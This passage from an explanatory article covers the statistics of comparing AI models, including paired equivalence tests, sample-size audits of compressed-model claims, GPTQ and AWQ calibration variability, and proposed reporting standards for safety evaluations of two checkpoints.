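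The sample sizes were better than this suggests. Five claims gave too little information or used an unsuitable measure. For the other 11, Singh supplied a margin of 2 points and estimated the discordant share from similar models. Ten had enough questions by that standard. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if the discordant share had been slightly lower. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

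The standard is too lenient, however. Singh's formula is 6.18 × ψ/m², which gives 80% power for a one-sided non-inferiority test. An equivalence test requires both one-sided tests to pass, which has only about a 60% probability when there is no true difference. Reaching 80% takes 8.56 × ψ/m², or nearly 40% more questions. Some of the ten claims may therefore fall short after all.

The audit's count of undersized evaluations also depends heavily on the margin. When Singh used each source's largest reported drop in accuracy as its margin, the count rose from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because those drops were measured results, not tolerances that anyone had set. Singh also published the full history of the count.

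Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. Accuracy changed by a median of 2.2 points, but exactly one of the two models was right on a median of 12% of questions. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right.

| Outcome | Older community models (1,398 comparisons) | Newer vendor models (309 comparisons) |
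|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because about 11 comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different. A comparison can be both because a real difference can be smaller than the margin. Most comparisons were neither, meaning the data could not show a difference but could not rule out one of 2 points either.

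Singh then compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Both methods were given the same five samples, for four models and two tests. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method changed with the sample. In one of them, the average scores on 1,000 mathematics questions were 0.58 points apart, while the two versions disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. Three of the five reversals were on this test, where 1,000 questions were too few to measure most of the gaps well. Averages over the five samples were steadier than single runs, as averages over training seeds would be.

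These were all ability tests. The discordant shares would probably be much smaller for harmful answers at rates near 2%, but a useful equivalence margin would also be smaller. At a discordant share of 1%, testing equivalence within 0.25 percentage points takes about 13,700 shared prompts.

### What a report should state

Singh proposes that reports declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, give the discordant share beside the gap, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for each question. Singh intends this standard for any two similar models, including two checkpoints.

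Kaur's template is more detailed but covers a different case, a test in which one model gave no harmful answers. Besides the exact counts and the dependence between answers, it includes the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, the cost ratio L, and the strongest claim the design supports. It also includes a positive control, which is a run of the same test on a model known to have the harmful capability. If the test rarely detects the capability in that model, its results are weak evidence about any other model. For comparing two checkpoints, the template also needs entries for the discordant prompts, the margin, the number of candidates tested and the judge's error rates.

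Anthropic's November 2026 advice starts with what the test measures. Anthropic warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and defines a safety evaluation as covering both how severe a harm would be and whether the model makes it more likely. Kaur considers severity later, requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. A report on two checkpoints needs both approaches, since a count of harmful answers doesn't distinguish mild failures from grave ones, and a severity score doesn't establish how much evidence is enough.

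ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Unlabelled error bars don't give readers enough information. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error, which contain the true value only about 68% of the time, and often don't label them. If A and B were 0.6 points apart, such bars would not overlap, yet the p-value would be about 0.15. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals. These can mislead in the other direction, because two 95% intervals that just touch imply a p-value of about 0.006. The clearest way to report a comparison is to give the interval for the gap itself.

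For A and B, in the case where they share 25 failures, a complete statement could be this short:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection | B was the only candidate, chosen before the test |
| Prompts | 2,000 unrelated prompts, the same for both checkpoints, one answer each |
| Harmful answers | 25 prompts for both, 15 for A alone, 5 for B alone |
| Labels | Two people read every answer without knowing which checkpoint wrote it |
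| Analysis | One test, after all the answers were in |
| Gap | 0.5 points in B's favour, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.94 |
| Margin | An increase of 0.25 points, fixed in advance and ruled out |
| Claim | B gives fewer harmful answers than A to prompts of this kind, under these settings |

The settings include the rule that turns an answer into a label. In one of Singh's checks, changing only the filter that extracts a model's final answer raised its mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

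Developers have good reason not to publish dangerous prompts and answers, but they can still release a numbered list that gives each prompt's family and both checkpoints' labels. With that list, an outsider can repeat the paired test, try another margin and calculate clustered standard errors.
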